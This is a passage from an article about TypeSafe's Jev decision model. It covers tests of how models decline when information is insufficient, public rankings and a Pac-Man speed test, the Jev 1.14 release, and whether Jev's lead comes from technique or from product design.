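Jev recognised only 3 of the 120 answerable cases. It never accepted a case that lacked information, but it ranked the cases less reliably than any of the four newer models. A lower threshold might therefore make Clef Flash useful for this job, but it would help Jev less. Zinner didn't test other thresholds.

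The last tests covered only the four newer models. When the right answer was missing from a list, all four chose "none of these" every time, even with the options reversed or under unfamiliar labels. Zinner then offered two separate ways to decline, one for a missing answer and one for insufficient information. All four recognised insufficient information in 12 cases out of 12. When the information was sufficient but the right answer was missing, the results differed:

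| Model | Correct out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 12 |
| Clef Flash | 12 |
| Perplexity Decider | 9 |
| Clef | 4 |

An agent could use this distinction to decide whether to propose new actions or search for more facts. The examples and the other options also changed between the two tests, so the second way to decline may not have caused the errors. With 12 cases per model, Clef's result is a reason to test for this problem, but the sample is too small to estimate how often it occurs.

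### Public rankings

Rankings of decision models appeared within weeks, and they place Jev differently. 智东西 reports that in October Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, ranked Jev second and OpenAI's Decisions API eleventh on its Decision Index. The index covers knowledge and avoiding false statements, reasoning, tool use, and classification. On the System One Index, from the research firm AIMultiple, Jev was seventh and OpenAI's service fourteenth. That index deserves less trust because 智东西 says only that it combines scores on various tasks, without naming the tasks or giving their weights.

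Opper AI, which sells infrastructure for AI developers, had models play Pac-Man, giving them a few hundred milliseconds at each junction to choose a direction. Over 100 games each, Jev 1.14 came first with an average of 3,597 points, and GPT-6 Luna came eighth with 2,568. The game rewards fast answers as well as good ones, so it is a reasonable test for software with tight deadlines, but it doesn't measure how accurately a model would do a task such as sorting support tickets.

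In TypeSafe's own test of eight sample workflows, Jev was 68% accurate and tied for third place with an OpenAI model, a weaker result than its marketing might suggest. When TypeSafe released the next version, Almeida advised developers to be cautious about benchmark results and to test Jev on their own work.

### Jev 1.14

TypeSafe released Jev 1.14 on 14 October without changing the price. 智东西 calls it a modest upgrade whose clearest gains should be in languages other than English, though TypeSafe still warns that Jev works less well in them than in English. It began as a preview, and TypeSafe expected to switch `jev-latest` to it about a week later.

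The more ambitious features are experimental and off by default. They include image input, the Box question type and a limit of about 262,000 tokens, roughly four times the usual 64,000. TypeSafe says in its announcement that their results are still too uneven to recommend them for production use. The longer limit calls for particular care because Jev lost accuracy on much shorter texts in LongBench.

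In the same announcement, TypeSafe revealed that version 1.13 had always been able to read images, and it now let developers turn that ability on. Image input had been one of the few clear differences between Jev and OpenAI's service when the beta opened a week earlier. A developer can put an image in the state, in a question or in the description of an option, for example to ask which of several product photos matches one from a customer. Within three days, *TypeSafe Jev .NET SDK 0.7.0* (Kempé, 2026), an unofficial toolkit for Microsoft's .NET programming platform, added support for images and Box.

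Jev still held a leading position in OpenRouter's usage rankings on 23 October, the day after OpenAI's general release. Those rankings count only requests sent through OpenRouter, so they exclude those that companies send directly to OpenAI or to a model inside their data platform. Most of the larger suppliers' customers already use one of those two routes.

### How much of Jev's lead is technique?

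TypeSafe worked on Jev for two years and credits a new architecture, sampler and training method. Two weeks after Jev's release, OpenAI showed a service with the same three question types, using a model it already had. Microsoft took about four weeks and used an open LLM. Neither company could have produced a plausible competitor so quickly if useful decisions depended on TypeSafe's unpublished architecture. This is consistent with the experiments with open models, in which the backbone mattered far more than the choice of readout, which made little difference.

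The competitors stayed much closer to Jev's product design. OpenAI adopted the same kinds of question and the same free output, Microsoft matched the price to a tenth of a cent, and Databricks made its function compatible with TypeSafe's API. OpenAI had the technical means to offer such a service long before September but, according to Handa, had not realized how many developers would want one.

But OpenAI's quick imitation costs more than twice as much as Jev for new input and ranked well below it on both indexes, so TypeSafe's training may still give Jev an advantage in accuracy for its price. The rankings aren't enough to confirm this, because the models differ in size, data and backbone as well as in technique. One informative test would be to run JEVal on the Decisions API. Luna beat Jev on that benchmark when it wrote its answers as text, so a score below Jev's would suggest that OpenAI's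 quick adaptation had reduced Luna's accuracy to gain speed.

Product design protects TypeSafe less than a secret technique would. A customer with software written for Jev can switch to a compatible rival in an afternoon and send it the same questions. Choosing new thresholds takes longer, as Clef Flash's scores below 0.5 show, but a company that kept its labelled test cases can do that too.
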